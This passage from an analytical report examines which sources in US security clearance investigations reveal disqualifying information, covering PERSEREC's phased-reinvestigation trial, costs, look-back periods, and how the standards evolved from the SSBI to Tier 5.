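Developed references were also the only source for just 14 of their 110 findings in refused cases (13 percent), compared with 27 percent in the survey as a whole. A serious problem presumably led investigators to more people who could confirm it. If so, the index is high partly because investigators had already found the problem.

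Interviews with employers and colleagues appear to matter more when a clearance is refused. Leaving out the polygraph, agencies had 104 findings in refused cases that came from a single source. Employment interviews supplied 25 of them, or 24 percent, twice their share in the full survey. The subject interview supplied 17 percent, compared with 28 percent in the full survey, while the shares for the police and developed references barely changed. The FBI explains part of the increase for employment interviews, because they were especially productive there and it refused everyone with adverse information. But a former boss is also an obvious source for irresponsible conduct, which made up 16 percent of the findings in refused cases.

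### Could agencies have refused the same people with fewer sources?

The DCI Security Committee tried to answer this question by dividing the sources into two groups. At least one source in the first group (federal files, the subject interview, police records and credit records) had contributed to 66 percent of the findings in refused cases. Adding employment records and interviews to that group raised the figure to 71 percent. Another 11 percent of the findings came only from the remaining sources (schools, neighbours, listed references and developed references). The other 18 percent came from neither group, mostly because only the polygraph had revealed them.

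The committee wrote that the pattern became "more pronounced" with the new grouping. This was inevitable, because adding a source to a group can only increase what the group covers. Choosing a grouping after seeing the results also makes the division seem more natural than it is. However, the committee's 1977 pilot had ended with the same grouping, so the later survey was partly a check on an earlier result.

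The pilot's result was more striking because it counted people as well as findings. It analysed 42 denials, leaving out those based only on foreign connections. Nine of the 42 depended entirely on the second group of sources when that group included employers, and none did when employers were moved to the first group. Schools, neighbours and references were the only source of 7 percent of the findings, but each person with one of those findings also had a damaging finding from another source.

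That does not prove the second group is useless. Even if the 42 cases had been a random sample, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. The larger survey could have settled the question, but the committee published only the number of findings. When the polygraph is added to the main group, schools, neighbours and references were the only sources of 31 findings in one table and 36 in another. Without those sources, agencies would have missed 14 percent of their refusals if each of the 36 findings was the only ground for a different refusal, but might have missed none if all of those people had other serious findings.

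Dropping several sources together can lose more findings than the sum of the individual cuts, as these figures show. Each of the four sources was the sole contributor to between zero and 14 findings, for a total of 18. As a group, they were the only contributors to at least 31. The difference consists of findings shared by two or more of the four.

### When the applicant had not supplied the key facts

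In 177 of the re-examined cases in Carney's 1996 study, the applicant had given no material information about the first issue. Agencies denied a clearance in 43 of these cases, and two more applicants resigned over security issues. Together, these 45 cases make up 25 percent of the 177, or 29 percent of those that had ended in an approval, a denial or a resignation.

Money was the issue in 17 of the 45 cases, personal conduct in 14 and drugs in nine. The other five concerned crime, mental health or a security violation. Foreign influence was the first issue in 15 percent of the full sample but does not appear among the refusals. Applicants tend to be open about foreign relatives, so few such cases would have been in this group to begin with.

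The number of issues made little difference. Agencies refused 25 percent of the people with one issue and 26 percent of those with two. Only seven people had three issues, too few to show a pattern.

A refusal rate of one in four is unusually high, and it shows that information from outside the questionnaire and interview often matters. But it doesn't show what share of all refusals depended on that information, because Carney gives no refusal rate for the applicants who did disclose. The group he selected for re-examination excluded 841 cases. If agencies refused 5 percent of those (42 people), the cases that rested on other sources would make up about half of all refusals; at 20 percent (168 people), they would make up about a fifth. Either rate is plausible, since everyone in the sample had an issue.

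The outside information also included the polygraph. In the 46 CIA cases where a polygraph examination supplied the material evidence, 20 people (43 percent) were refused a clearance or had one revoked. In the other 131 cases, which are the ones relevant to ordinary interviews and records, 25 people (19 percent) were. Carney does not break down those 25 by source, so a reader cannot tell whether employers, former spouses or credit reports led to those decisions. The figures must once have existed, because the reviewers rated how serious the information from each source was.

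### What starts a revocation

Clearance holders have already passed at least one investigation, but they can still fail a later one. In the 1978-79 survey, 49 of the 254 refusals involved people who had already been through a full background investigation. The most common problem among them was drugs or alcohol. Most of the damaging information was no more than five years old, so much of it probably did not exist at the time of the first investigation.

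Fischer and Morgan examined how the Defense Department learns about people whose clearances it revokes. Its five main adjudication offices revoked 2,033 clearances in fiscal 1998. The researchers set out to review the files of all officers, civilian employees and contractors, everyone who had lost access to sensitive compartmented information, and one in five of the remaining enlisted personnel. After exclusions, they had 864 cases: 413 enlisted personnel, 85 officers, 197 civilians and 169 contractors.

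For each case they recorded the "trigger event", the first report that put the clearance in doubt.

| What started the case | Enlisted | Officers | Civilians | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reinvestigation | 6% | 13% | 28% | 21% |
| Investigation for a higher clearance | 12% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| National agency check | 3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Positive drug test | 17% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
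| Report of a crime, or a prosecution | 31% | 31% | 14% | 1% |
| Special investigative inquiry | 1% | 0% | 7% | 43% |
| Anything else, or unknown | 30% | 31% | 38% | 8% |

Only 5.8 percent of the enlisted cases began with a reinvestigation. Fischer and Morgan found about the same proportion among those who had served long enough to have one, so the low figure is probably not due to people leaving before their first reinvestigation. They think it is low because the military watches its members closely, so a commander, a drug test or the police will usually expose a problem first. The civilian figure of 28 percent fits this explanation, since civilian employees have more privacy.

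The enlisted column needs a correction because it gives too much weight to people who had lost access to compartmented information. They were about a tenth of the enlisted revocations but more than a third of the enlisted sample, and the published percentages count every case equally. Their cases rarely began with a drug test, so weighting them and the other enlisted cases by their true numbers raises the share that began with a drug test from 17 to about 22 percent. It also lowers the share that began with a reinvestigation to about 5 percent. With the same weighting, roughly one in ten revocations across the whole department began with a reinvestigation.

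The contractor column is harder to use because the first source is unknown for 43 percent of the contractors. Officials open a special investigative inquiry to resolve an allegation, so somebody had already reported something, but the files often did not record who.

Of the 860 cases with a recorded trigger, only two began when a relative or colleague came forward, and 14 began with the clearance holder's own report. These figures count only unprompted reports. When a colleague revealed something to an investigator during a reinvestigation, the researchers recorded the reinvestigation as the trigger, so the table doesn't show which parts of a reinvestigation produced the information.

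### The sources behind the final decision

An agency that intends to revoke a clearance sends a statement of reasons, which usually covers much more than the event that started the case. More than 80 percent of the statements to military personnel listed at least three reasons. Fischer and Morgan matched the reasons to their sources and counted 3,915 source references, about four and a half per case.

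The subject of the investigation was the largest source in all four groups, supplying 16 to 19 percent of the references. For military personnel, supervisors and the unit's security office each supplied 13 percent. Supervisors supplied a much smaller share for civilians and contractors. Police reports supplied 8 to 10 percent in all four groups, and local agency checks were particularly useful for contractors, supplying 13 percent.

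Fischer and Morgan credited the subject with anything said in response to a request for information, including answers to criminal investigators, so the subject's share does not mean that people readily confess. Suppose the engineer now has her clearance and the police arrest her for drunk driving. If she admits to the security office that she had been drinking, she counts as a source for her revocation, even though the arrest had already exposed the problem.

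An investigator may also lack supervisors and security offices as sources for a new applicant. Her past employers can describe her behavior, but nobody has yet seen her handle secrets. The high scores for workplace sources in revocations are consistent with the 1978-79 results for employers, but they partly reflect daily contact on the job.

### Neighbours and former spouses

Neighbours and former spouses each supplied less than 1 percent of the references in all four groups. Fischer and Morgan concluded that "one may question" whether seeking them out is worth the resources. But former spouses had the highest undisclosed yield of any source in Carney's table.

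The findings conflict mostly because the researchers counted different things. Fischer and Morgan calculated each source's share of all references, without knowing how often investigators had approached it, whereas Carney's yields take that into account. In Carney's sample, former spouses and neighbours each gave issue information in exactly 100 cases. Fischer and Morgan's method would have credited each with about 3 percent of all the times a source revealed an issue. But investigators had interviewed former spouses in only 163 cases and neighbours in 983.

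Three percent is still more than 1 percent, so something else must have lowered the revocation figures. Many enlisted people are young, so fewer of them will have been divorced. A case that begins with a failed drug test may also never require an interview with a former spouse.

The study may have undercounted interviews. The files did not contain the investigators' reports, so the researchers relied on letters, statements of reasons and appeal decisions. They also inferred a source when the information could have come from nowhere else. If a statement mentioned an arrest and conviction, they recorded both a police report and a local court check. They could not infer in the same way that a neighbour had described the incident, so the method favours official records over interviews.

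Together, the two studies give reasonable grounds for dropping routine interviews with neighbours, who do poorly by either measure, but not interviews with former spouses. Agencies interview former spouses in one case out of six, so they would save relatively little by dropping these interviews, and they would lose the source most likely to reveal something the applicant had left out.

### Is variety valuable in itself?

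Fischer and Morgan also concluded that investigators should continue to draw on a wide variety of sources. They found at least 23 types of source for criminal conduct and 17 for drug use, and found that no three or four types could cover an issue on their own.

The number of source types is weak evidence that every source is needed. In a large enough collection of files, almost every source will turn up at least once, including those that only repeat what others said. Fischer and Morgan did not measure how often each source supplied information that no other source did, so we can't tell how many revocations would have failed without a particular one. Their doubts about neighbours show that they did not think every source was worth its cost.

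Different sources revealed different problems. Creditors were the main source on money, medical records on mental health, and police and local checks on alcohol and crime. Reinvestigations revealed a good deal about personal conduct but little about drinking or drug use. An agency that relied on drug tests and police reports would catch many of the enlisted cases but miss many of the problems that led civilians to lose their clearances, because civilian cases most often began with financial problems. This supports keeping sources that cover different subjects, but gives much less support to adding another acquaintance who knows roughly what the last one knew.

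The study cannot show how useful references were, because its coding form had no category for them. Information from listed or developed references would mostly have been coded under the investigation as a whole. But the researchers noticed that a number of the statements of reasons quoted unnamed sources, some of whom had declined to recommend the person for a position of trust. In every such case, they judged that the other evidence would have supported the revocation on its own.

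That is the study's most direct evidence that agencies could do without references, but it has an important gap. Fischer and Morgan examined finished cases, in which investigators had already collected the police reports and credit records. By then an adjudicator no longer needed the reference's account, but Fischer and Morgan did not have the investigators' reports, so they could not tell whether the reference had told the investigator where to look.

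## What is lost when investigators do fewer interviews or look back fewer years?

Closed files show which sources reported a problem, but not whether investigators would have learned of it without a particular interview. To measure directly what is lost by skipping sources, an agency has to close cases without them and then go back and use them. The Defense Department did this in fiscal 2003 with references and neighbours, for people who already held Top Secret clearances. The evidence on how many years an investigation should cover is weaker because it comes from closed files.

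### Three sources that flag most problems

The trial grew out of research on reinvestigations, which the department was struggling to complete on time. A March 2001 hearing, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Defense Security Service* (2002), covered the department's backlog.

That year, six experienced adjudicators and investigators reviewed 4,721 reinvestigation files from the Defense Department, the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). They recorded which sources had given issue-relevant information, which helps establish an issue of possible current security concern. According to PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, most files contained no such information, and fewer than 5 percent led the agency to act.

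The questionnaire, the subject interview and the credit report were the most productive sources at all four agencies. According to PERSEREC's later summary, the three together flagged 87 to 95 percent of the files that contained issue-relevant information and 92 to 100 percent of the files that led to administrative action. The ranges presumably reflect differences between the agencies.

Flagging a file is much easier than revealing every issue in it, because one issue is enough to flag it. If the engineer mentions an overdue credit card bill at her reinvestigation but not her drinking, the three sources have still flagged her file.

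At the agency with the worst result, the three sources also gave no warning in about 8 percent of the files that led to action. This was probably a small number of people, since fewer than 236 of the 4,721 files led to action. But reinvestigations exist to find these cases, and PERSEREC did not propose relying on the three sources alone.

### The two-phase rule

Heuer, Crawford and colleagues (2001) used the same files in *A New Approach to the SSBI-PR* to test several ways of splitting a reinvestigation into two phases. The version they preferred divides the sources as follows:

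- Phase 1 consists of the questionnaire, the subject interview, the credit report, national and local agency checks, interviews with current supervisors or colleagues, interviews with former spouses, and employment, education and medical sources. It also includes miscellaneous sources such as security managers and divorce records.
- Phase 2 consists of listed references, developed references, neighbours, and residence records such as leases.

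If any Phase 1 source gives issue-relevant information, the investigator expands the case and uses the Phase 2 sources too. Otherwise, the investigator closes the case. PERSEREC compares this to medical screening, in which the first results determine whether a patient needs more tests.

The threshold for expanding a case is fairly low. PERSEREC's training materials for the trial's evaluators list grounds such as a single alcohol-related arrest, a bankruptcy within the period under investigation, and debts of $2,000 or more that are at least 90 days overdue. Any falsification or omission is also enough, as is a single unconfirmed report of behaviour that suggests emotional instability. Foreign relatives, friends or travel generally are not enough on their own. The low threshold makes the rule safer because a case can be expanded when a Phase 1 source contains only a sign of a problem.

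Heuer and colleagues chose the split and estimated its losses from the same files, which tends to make a rule look better than it will on new cases. The Defense Security Service, which carried out the department's investigations at the time, therefore ran a pilot. According to PERSEREC's summary, the June 2002 report on the pilot concluded that phasing would miss very little information, and none in any case on which an adjudicator would have acted. The CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office also found phasing feasible in their own analyses. That summer the department approved a one-year trial.

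### What the trial missed

The Defense Security Service completed 15,668 reinvestigations under the new rule in fiscal 2003. It expanded 2,341 of them (15 percent) and closed the other 13,327 without using the Phase 2 sources. To find out what it had missed, the agency reopened a random sample of 391 unexpanded cases and carried out the missing interviews and residence checks. Two evaluators, each with more than 30 years in counterintelligence, then reviewed the files.

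In 387 of the 391 cases, the extra work produced no issue-relevant information. PERSEREC describes what it produced in the other four:

- A developed reference said the man had recently married a British citizen, and a listed reference said he was about to. His former spouse reported that he had kept in touch with a Latvian nanny he once employed, had visited her in Latvia, and had earlier been engaged to a Russian woman.
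- A neighbour thought the person might be behind on some bills, but suspected a mix-up in the post.
- A developed reference said the person spent a lot of money, which could be a sign of unexplained wealth.
- A developed reference had heard that the person took part in an alcohol abuse programme while stationed in Japan.

The evaluators thought all four cases had limited security significance, which seems right for the first three. The most interesting details in the first case came from the former spouse, whom the rule puts in Phase 1 anyway. The alcohol report is harder to dismiss because, although it was only hearsay, an adjudicator would have wanted to know about the treatment if it was recent and the person had hidden it.

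Four misses in 391 cases is a rate of 1.02 percent, slightly more than the "less than 1%" in PERSEREC's report. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is 0.28 to 2.60 percent. At the 1.02 percent rate, all 13,327 unexpanded cases would include about 136 misses, with a range of 37 to 346 based on the confidence interval.

The 1 percent figure is low partly because most clearance holders have nothing to find. The share of people with a problem whom the rule missed is more informative. If all 2,341 expanded cases contained issue-relevant information, then 136 misses would be about 5 percent of all cases with such information, with a range of roughly 2 to 13 percent, which is still a small loss.

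The trial was also too small to show whether phasing loses information that would lead to a refused clearance. *Screening of Personnel Security Investigations*, Crawford and Riedel's 1995 test of 12,212 completed investigations, recorded 16 refusals among 3,872 Top Secret reinvestigations, or 0.4 percent. At that rate, 391 ordinary cases would include only one or two refusals, and cases that had already passed Phase 1 should include fewer. Even if about one in 130 cases contained decisive information, a sample of 391 could plausibly contain none. That rate would mean about 100 such cases in the year, more than the 65 or so refusals that the 1995 rate would predict for all 15,668 reinvestigations.

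The 2001 file review and the pilot, which the department ran the same year, are therefore the better evidence on decisive information. Both suggest that phasing loses very little of it. The trial is good evidence that phasing also loses little ordinary issue-relevant information.

Two features of the trial may have made misses look rarer than they were. The sample came only from cases that closed in the first half of the fiscal year, when the agency completed 2,233 of the 15,668 cases. Those cases had opened and closed within six months, so they were probably simpler than average. The investigators who did the extra interviews may also have known that the agency had already closed the cases, which would have given them less reason to track down a neighbour who was hard to reach.

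### Why disagreements did little harm

The rule depends on investigators recognising issue-relevant information, and they often disagreed with the evaluators about what counted. The evaluators reviewed the 391 reopened cases and another 214 that the agency had expanded. The table shows how often the Phase 2 sources were useful in each group.

| Agency's decision | Evaluators' decision | Cases | Cases in which Phase 2 gave issue-relevant information |
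|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | 370 | 1 |
| Close | Expand | 21 | 3 |
| Expand | Close | 42 | 1 |
| Expand | Expand | 172 | Not reported |

The evaluators would have expanded 21 of the cases that the agency closed. In one, the clearance holder had denied having any seriously overdue debts, but the credit report showed two recent ones totalling $1,060. In another, divorce records contained an allegation of heavy drinking and violence. In a third, the clearance holder's former husband had "nothing good" to say about her and thought it would be better for her if he didn't give an interview.

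They would have closed 42 of the cases that the agency expanded. In one, the person had forgotten to list a trip to Korea for a military exercise. In another, the person had witnessed a security incident but was not responsible for it. In a third, a police check had turned up an assault arrest that clearly belonged to somebody else.

Most of these disagreements made no difference because the disputed cases were borderline, and references and neighbours rarely had anything to add. Phase 2 was useful in only four of the 63 disputed cases. Crawford and Riedel found a similar pattern in 1995. Adjudicators disagreed with analysts on 11 percent of the cases the analysts had rated as clean, but refused only one of the 2,896 people in that group.

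The evaluators' judgment was still somewhat better than the agency's. Phase 2 was useful in one in seven of the 21 cases they wanted to expand, compared with one in 370 of those they agreed to close. If their decisions had applied to the whole year, the agency would have expanded about 260 more cases and reduced its misses from about 136 to about 45. These estimates are based on five useful Phase 2 results, and the 214 expanded cases were a convenience sample. The evaluators also had the Phase 2 reports in the same file when they judged Phase 1, so hindsight may have helped them.

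The one useful case that the evaluators would have closed shows how much the rule depends on the subject interview. A listed reference said the person was taking Prozac for depression. The person had reported only marriage counselling on the questionnaire, and the interviewer had not identified mental health as an issue. PERSEREC could not tell who was right, but a more thorough interviewer might have settled the question without the reference.

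The table's last row is missing a figure because PERSEREC set out to record how often references and neighbours were useful in expanded cases but did not report the result in its evaluation. The trial shows that Phase 2 adds little when Phase 1 is clean, but without that figure it is unclear how much Phase 2 adds in other cases.

### What the interviews cost

PERSEREC estimated that phasing reduced the cost of the year's reinvestigations by 22 percent. The calculation has three steps:

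- An earlier analysis of 112,928 reinvestigations had found that interviews with references and neighbours made up about 42 percent of the cost.
- In early 2002 a new policy allowed one person to count as more than one type of reference. PERSEREC estimated that this reduced the average number of Phase 2 interviews from 3.8 to 2.4 per case, or to 63 percent of the old number. Multiplying 42 percent by 0.63 gives 26 percent.
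- Investigators skipped these interviews in 85 percent of cases, and 85 percent of 26 percent is 22 percent.

A mistake in the second step understates the saving. If a reinvestigation used to cost $100, the Phase 2 interviews cost $42 and everything else cost $58. Under the new policy, the interviews cost about $26.50 and the total falls to $84.50, so skipping them saves 31 percent of the new cost, not 26 percent. Across all cases, the saving is about 27 percent of what the year's work would have cost without phasing.

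Neither figure is precise. The true saving was a little higher because investigators also skipped residence records, for which PERSEREC had no cost data. But the calculation leaves out any extra cost of handling an expanded case in two stages.

In *Estimating Costs of Personnel Security Investigations Conducted by the Defense Investigative Service*, Wiskoff and Crawford (1995) estimated that a first-time Top Secret investigation cost an average of $1,271 in fiscal 1993, and a reinvestigation $667. First-time investigations included an average of 11.56 interviews with people other than the applicant, and reinvestigations 6.37. In both, those interviews took about half the time investigators spent on interviews and record checks.

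In their data, the agency spent about $158 million on investigations, or $105 for each hour of interviews and record checks once travel, report writing and supervision are included. An interview with someone other than the applicant took 29 minutes on average, so it cost roughly $51. A credit check cost about $4.

The next table combines these prices with the undisclosed yields from Carney's 1996 study to show roughly what the government paid for each report of something the applicant had not disclosed.

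| Source | Cost per case, fiscal 1993 | Cost per undisclosed report |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report | $4 | $54 |
| Former spouses | $51 | $410 |
| Employers and colleagues | $51 | $910 |
| Local agency checks | $38 | $1,160 |
| Developed references | $51 | $1,220 |
| Listed references | $51 | $1,560 |
| Neighbours | $51 | $2,160 |

The figures in the interview rows are calculated from one interview of each type per case. Investigators usually spoke to several references, neighbours and colleagues, so the true costs for those groups were probably two or three times as high. The figure for former spouses should be closer to the true cost, since few people have more than one. All of Carney's cases contained an issue, so for ordinary applicants the cost of every source would be several times higher again.

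In the table, a forgotten bill counts as much as a hidden drinking problem, so the table isn't enough to decide which sources to keep. But the differences between sources are very large, and the three types of interview that phasing postpones are the three most expensive sources in the table.

### Would phasing work for first-time applicants?

The people in the trial differed from ordinary applicants. Of the 391 whose cases the agency reopened, 74 percent were military personnel, 25 percent were contractors and only three people were civilian employees. The group was 87 percent male, and 96 percent of its members were US citizens by birth. Everyone already held a clearance, so an earlier investigation had screened out some of the people with serious problems.

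First-time applicants do have more problems than people being reinvestigated. Crawford and Riedel found that 12 percent of first-time Top Secret investigations were completely clean, compared with 18 percent of reinvestigations. Refusals were also more common, at 1.3 percent against 0.4 percent. Analysts found major derogatory information in 19 percent of first-time cases and 13 percent of reinvestigations. If expansions rose in the same proportion, investigators would expand about 22 percent of first-time cases and could still close the rest early.

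The number of misses is harder to predict, but Carney's data give an upper limit. References and neighbours gave 93 undisclosed reports in his 1,028 first-time cases. If each report came from a different case, and no Phase 1 source had flagged any of those cases, phasing would have missed 9 percent of the applicants with an issue. The real figure must be lower, because the sources often duplicated one another, and could well be close to the 5 percent estimated for reinvestigations.

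Reviewers could run a direct test at little cost by taking completed first-time investigations that include references and neighbours and counting the cases in which only those sources raised an issue. The phasing research on reinvestigations began this way. Carney's team coded the sources for every issue, so its records should once have contained the answer. PERSEREC, the obvious organisation to run such a test, closed in October 2024.

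PERSEREC's trials covered only reinvestigations, as did the rule change that the President approved in December 2004 and OPM announced to agencies. ClearanceJobs describes later standards that remove much of the fieldwork from Top Secret investigations, but these standards are not trials, so they don't show what the omitted interviews would have found.

A count based on old files would also miss changes in behaviour. If applicants learn that investigators interview neighbours only when something else looks wrong, they have a reason to admit less. The one-year trial could not test this either, because few clearance holders probably knew about the new rule, let alone adjusted to it.

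Agencies could reduce this problem by doing the Phase 2 interviews in a small random share of clean cases. At 5 percent, the Defense Security Service would have expanded another 666 cases in fiscal 2003 and lost only a twentieth of its savings. Clearance holders would know that investigators might call their references, and the agency could keep measuring what it was missing.

### Seven years or ten?

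Agencies can also save work by covering fewer years. Carney examined cutting the period for first-time investigations from ten years to seven. Seven years was enough to reveal the issue in 97.6 percent of all cases, but in only 86.6 percent of cases where the applicant had not supplied it.

| Years covered | Issue revealed, all 1,021 cases | Issue revealed, 187 cases in which the applicant had not supplied it |
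|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 34.8% |
| 1 | 91.1% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 66.8% |
| 5 | 96.4% | 80.2% |
| 7 | 97.6% | 86.6% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Both columns show the same loss of 25 cases, in which investigators had to look back more than seven years to find the issue. Those cases are 13.4 percent of 187 and 2.4 percent of 1,021. Carney reached the larger total by adding the 834 cases in which the applicant had supplied the issue, and he counted all of them as needing no look-back.

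That method makes sense only if applicants keep disclosing old problems. If officials also limited the questionnaire to the past seven years, an applicant with a nine-year-old drug problem would have no reason to mention it, and the 97.6 percent figure would fall. The figure is much stronger evidence for searching other sources over fewer years than for having the questionnaire cover fewer years.

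The 100 percent in the last row doesn't show that ten years is enough, because the investigations generally went back only ten years. Of the 25 cases that a seven-year search would have missed, an eighth year would have caught ten, a ninth one more, and a tenth the remaining 14. Reviewers may have rounded some dates to the ten-year limit, so the exact benefit of each extra year is uncertain.

### Old problems and refusals

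Of the 45 re-examined cases that ended in a denial or a resignation over security issues, six (13.3 percent) depended on a source that investigators could reach only by going back eight to ten years. After Carney removed the cases in which a CIA polygraph examination had supplied the material evidence, 25 denials and resignations remained, and only one of them (4 percent) required looking back more than seven years.

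Carney's explanation is that people in the polygraph cases admitted an old problem during the examination, and investigators then verified it through older records or acquaintances. On this view, the extra years helped investigators confirm problems that people had already admitted.

This argument is reasonable, but 25 cases are too few to give it much support. Even if they had been a random sample, one in 25 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 20 percent. Excluding the polygraph cases also excludes people whose old problems an ordinary investigation had missed. An agency without a polygraph would never have learned about some of those problems, so the 4 percent figure doesn't measure how many old problems such an agency misses.

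Carney also writes in his conclusions that the 2.4 percent of cases beyond seven years "accounted for 15% of denials". The correct share is 13.3 percent, and only of the denials and resignations among the re-examined cases. He did not report the age of the problem in denials where the applicant had been open about it.

The survey of 1978-79 cases is a useful check because it recorded how far back an investigation had to go, whether or not the applicant had admitted the problem. The DCI Security Committee had this figure for 228 of its 254 refused cases. A five-year investigation would have missed the disqualifying information in 22 percent of them, a seven-year investigation in 11 percent (24 cases), a 10-year investigation in 3 percent (six cases), and a 15-year investigation in none.

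If the agencies had reduced the period from ten years to seven, they would therefore have missed information in about 8 percent of their refusals. Some of those people had other findings against them, so probably fewer would have gained a clearance. The survey's refusals also came disproportionately from CIA polygraph cases and FBI applicants. Even so, the result suggests that Carney's 4 percent is too low as a general estimate of the share of refusals that depend on such information.

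Agencies can use different periods for different sources and applicants. The committee noted that investigators looked as far back as necessary in any case with potentially adverse information. Under that policy, a seven-year limit misses an old problem only if nothing more recent reveals it. An applicant's admission of an old offence during a polygraph examination would trigger a longer search, so the agency could still verify most such admissions, which account for five of Carney's six old cases.

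Some sources also yield more old information than others. In the 1978-79 survey, police checks had a productivity index of 3.08 for information at least seven years old, compared with 1.85 for developed references and 0.89 for employment interviews. Carney found the same contrast in undisclosed information. A seven-year limit would have captured 96 percent of what employers and colleagues reported, but only 82 percent of what local agency checks revealed and 85 percent of what former spouses reported.

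The case for looking back ten years is therefore strongest for police records, which are fairly cheap to check, and for former spouses, who are few. It is much weaker for interviews at old workplaces, which take up an investigator's time. The federal investigative standards, which CustomsMobile reproduces, vary the period in a similar way. They require references who together cover at least the last seven years, a financial review of the same period, and neighbours from only the last three years. However, they require an interview with any former spouse the applicant divorced within the last ten years.

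## Which sources has the US government dropped, and which does it still require?

The US government quickly acted on the phasing research, but only for people who already held clearances. In 2008 it approved a much deeper cut to the investigation for first-time Top Secret applicants, but never carried it out. The investigation it sells today still includes references, neighbours, colleagues and former spouses, though fewer of them than before.

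### Phased reinvestigations from 2005

Until the end of 2004, investigators had to cover references and neighbours in every Top Secret reinvestigation. On 11 December 2004 the President approved an amendment that let them skip both if nothing of security concern had come up. PERSEREC's trial, which ended a little over a year earlier, had found these sources added something in only about 1 percent of such cases.

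OPM's *Reinvestigation Products for Positions Requiring Q, Top Secret or SCI Access* (2005) announced a phased reinvestigation that agencies could buy from 1 October 2005, though they could still buy the full version. OPM switched a case to the full version before work began, and charged the higher price, if the clearance holder answered yes to certain questions on the form about foreign citizenship, some foreign activities, mental health treatment, police records, illegal drugs, alcohol, earlier clearance problems or ties to groups that favour violent overthrow of the government. If an investigator found such a problem later, OPM expanded the case and added a surcharge.

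Debt was on neither list, which is odd because finances are a common ground for refusal. In PERSEREC's trial, debts of $2,000 that were 90 days overdue were enough to expand a case. OPM left the decision to expand a case over debt to the agency, which could ask for more work after the case had closed. The omission probably did little harm when debt was the only problem, since a credit report and a lender can prove a default better than a neighbour can. It mattered more if the debt came from gambling or drinking that only friends knew about.

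OPM also moved interviews and records about education into the part that investigators could skip. PERSEREC had kept them in the first phase.

### The 2008 plan to end most interviews

In December 2008 the Director of National Intelligence and OPM approved new standards that extended the same idea to first-time applicants. According to the Joint Security and Suitability Reform Team's *Security and Suitability Process Reform* (2008), the government was supposed to start with the questionnaire and automated searches of commercial and government databases. At the highest of three tiers, which covered Top Secret access, an investigator would also interview the applicant in depth. Investigators would do most other fieldwork only if these steps flagged a possible issue.

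ClearanceJobs listed the sources that Top Secret investigations would lose under this plan. If the engineer had applied under it, an investigator would have interviewed her supervisors from the last three years and read her employment records for the same period. Unless something raised a concern, nobody would have spoken to her references, neighbours, classmates or former husband, a second person at each workplace, or anyone from her earlier jobs.

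The reform team wrote that research had shown flagging to be "as effective as traditional field leads at identifying cases with issues", but gave no figures. The claim is plausible because the questionnaire, interview and credit report flagged many files in the 2001 review, but that review covered only people who already held clearances.

The plan also dropped interviews with former spouses, which the phasing rule had deliberately kept. Nothing in the phasing trial supported removing them.

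William Henderson, the retired investigator who wrote the ClearanceJobs account, had two other objections. Many applicants aged 18 to 23 have barely worked, so their friends and classmates may know far more about them than a supervisor does. He also expected the plan to save less than promised, because the routine interviews in an SSBI provided enough detail to settle many issues, and without them a much larger share of cases would need extra work.

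### Why the plan failed

The reform team planned to start with selected groups in 2009, but the new standards depended on automated record checks that the government was still building. Agencies were to keep using the old standards until the new ones took effect. According to a later ClearanceJobs timeline, nothing happened in 2009, and by early 2010 it was clear that the government had scrapped the plan.

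The most likely reason is that the technology wasn't ready, although neither account says so directly. The standards also had a legal problem. They didn't require reinvestigating people in public trust positions, which are sensitive jobs that don't always involve secrets, but an executive order made those reinvestigations mandatory five weeks after officials approved the standards.

In August 2010, OPM and the Director of National Intelligence issued a replacement that was essentially the old system without a few redundant investigations. According to ClearanceJobs' *security clearance investigations process updated* (2011), little changed for Top Secret applicants, whose investigations still included four social references and any former spouse divorced within the past ten years.

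### What the 2012 standards kept

The two offices approved another set of standards in December 2012, this time with five tiers. Tier 3 covers Secret clearances and Tier 5 replaced the SSBI. The official aim, according to *Tier 3 Implementation of Federal Investigative Standards*, was to make the quality of investigations more consistent. Tier 3 did not begin until October 2015, and in December 2017 GAO reported that agencies still had difficulty with parts of the standards.

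The government treats the 2012 standards as "For Official Use Only", so its reasons for keeping or cutting each source aren't public. But CACI's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule Price List* (2022), a catalogue from a company that sells investigations to federal agencies, describes the fieldwork in each tier. The next table compares that fieldwork with the 2008 plan and the older SSBI standard, part of which appears in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

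| Source | SSBI | 2008 plan | Tier 5 | Tier 5 reinvestigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | Four, at least two of them developed | None | One, listed or developed | None |
| Neighbours | For homes in the last 3 years | None | One, for the current home | None |
| Supervisors and colleagues | For jobs in the last 7 years | Supervisors only, last 3 years | Two for each job in the last 5 years | Two for each job since the last investigation |
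| Former spouses | Divorced in the last 10 years | None | Divorced in the last 5 years | Divorced since the last investigation |
| People at schools | Last 3 years | None | Two for each main course of study in the last 3 years | None |
| Local police | Last 10 years | Last 5 years | Last 7 years, and some crimes from any date | Since the last investigation, and some crimes from any date |

Investigators generally conduct interviews about a job only if it lasted at least six months. In a reinvestigation, they look back no more than seven years for jobs, divorces and routine police records. The SSBI column shows the standard that CustomsMobile reproduces, so its rules on neighbours and former spouses are older than the ones investigators follow for Tier 5.

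CACI's list reflects official guidance from 2018 and 2020 as well as the 2012 standards, so it can't show exactly when each cut took place. Overall, the cuts fit the evidence quite well. The number of references fell from four to one, and a single neighbour is now enough. Routine fieldwork no longer includes residence records, which revealed nothing undisclosed in Carney's sample. Investigators also don't recheck facts that cannot change, such as a degree.

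Employers and colleagues, who did much better as sources in the studies, kept a larger role. The investigator has to find two people for each job, one of whom must have supervised the applicant on site. The routine police search covers seven years, but investigators must obtain records of any felony, firearms or domestic violence case, however old it is. This rule also makes sense, because police records revealed old problems more often than any other source.

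The five-year limit on former spouses is harder to defend. Carney found that even a seven-year limit would lose 15 percent of the undisclosed information former spouses provided, so a five-year limit presumably loses more. The investigator does collect divorce records from the last seven years, but a court file may contain nothing about an ex-husband's drinking or hidden debts.

Suppose the engineer has lived in one home and held two long jobs in the last five years, and that she divorced three years ago. Tier 5 requires seven interviews, with a neighbour, a reference, her former husband and four people from work. The average first-time Top Secret investigation in fiscal 1993 included 11.56 interviews. Her case is only one example, but it gives an idea of how much fieldwork the government has dropped.

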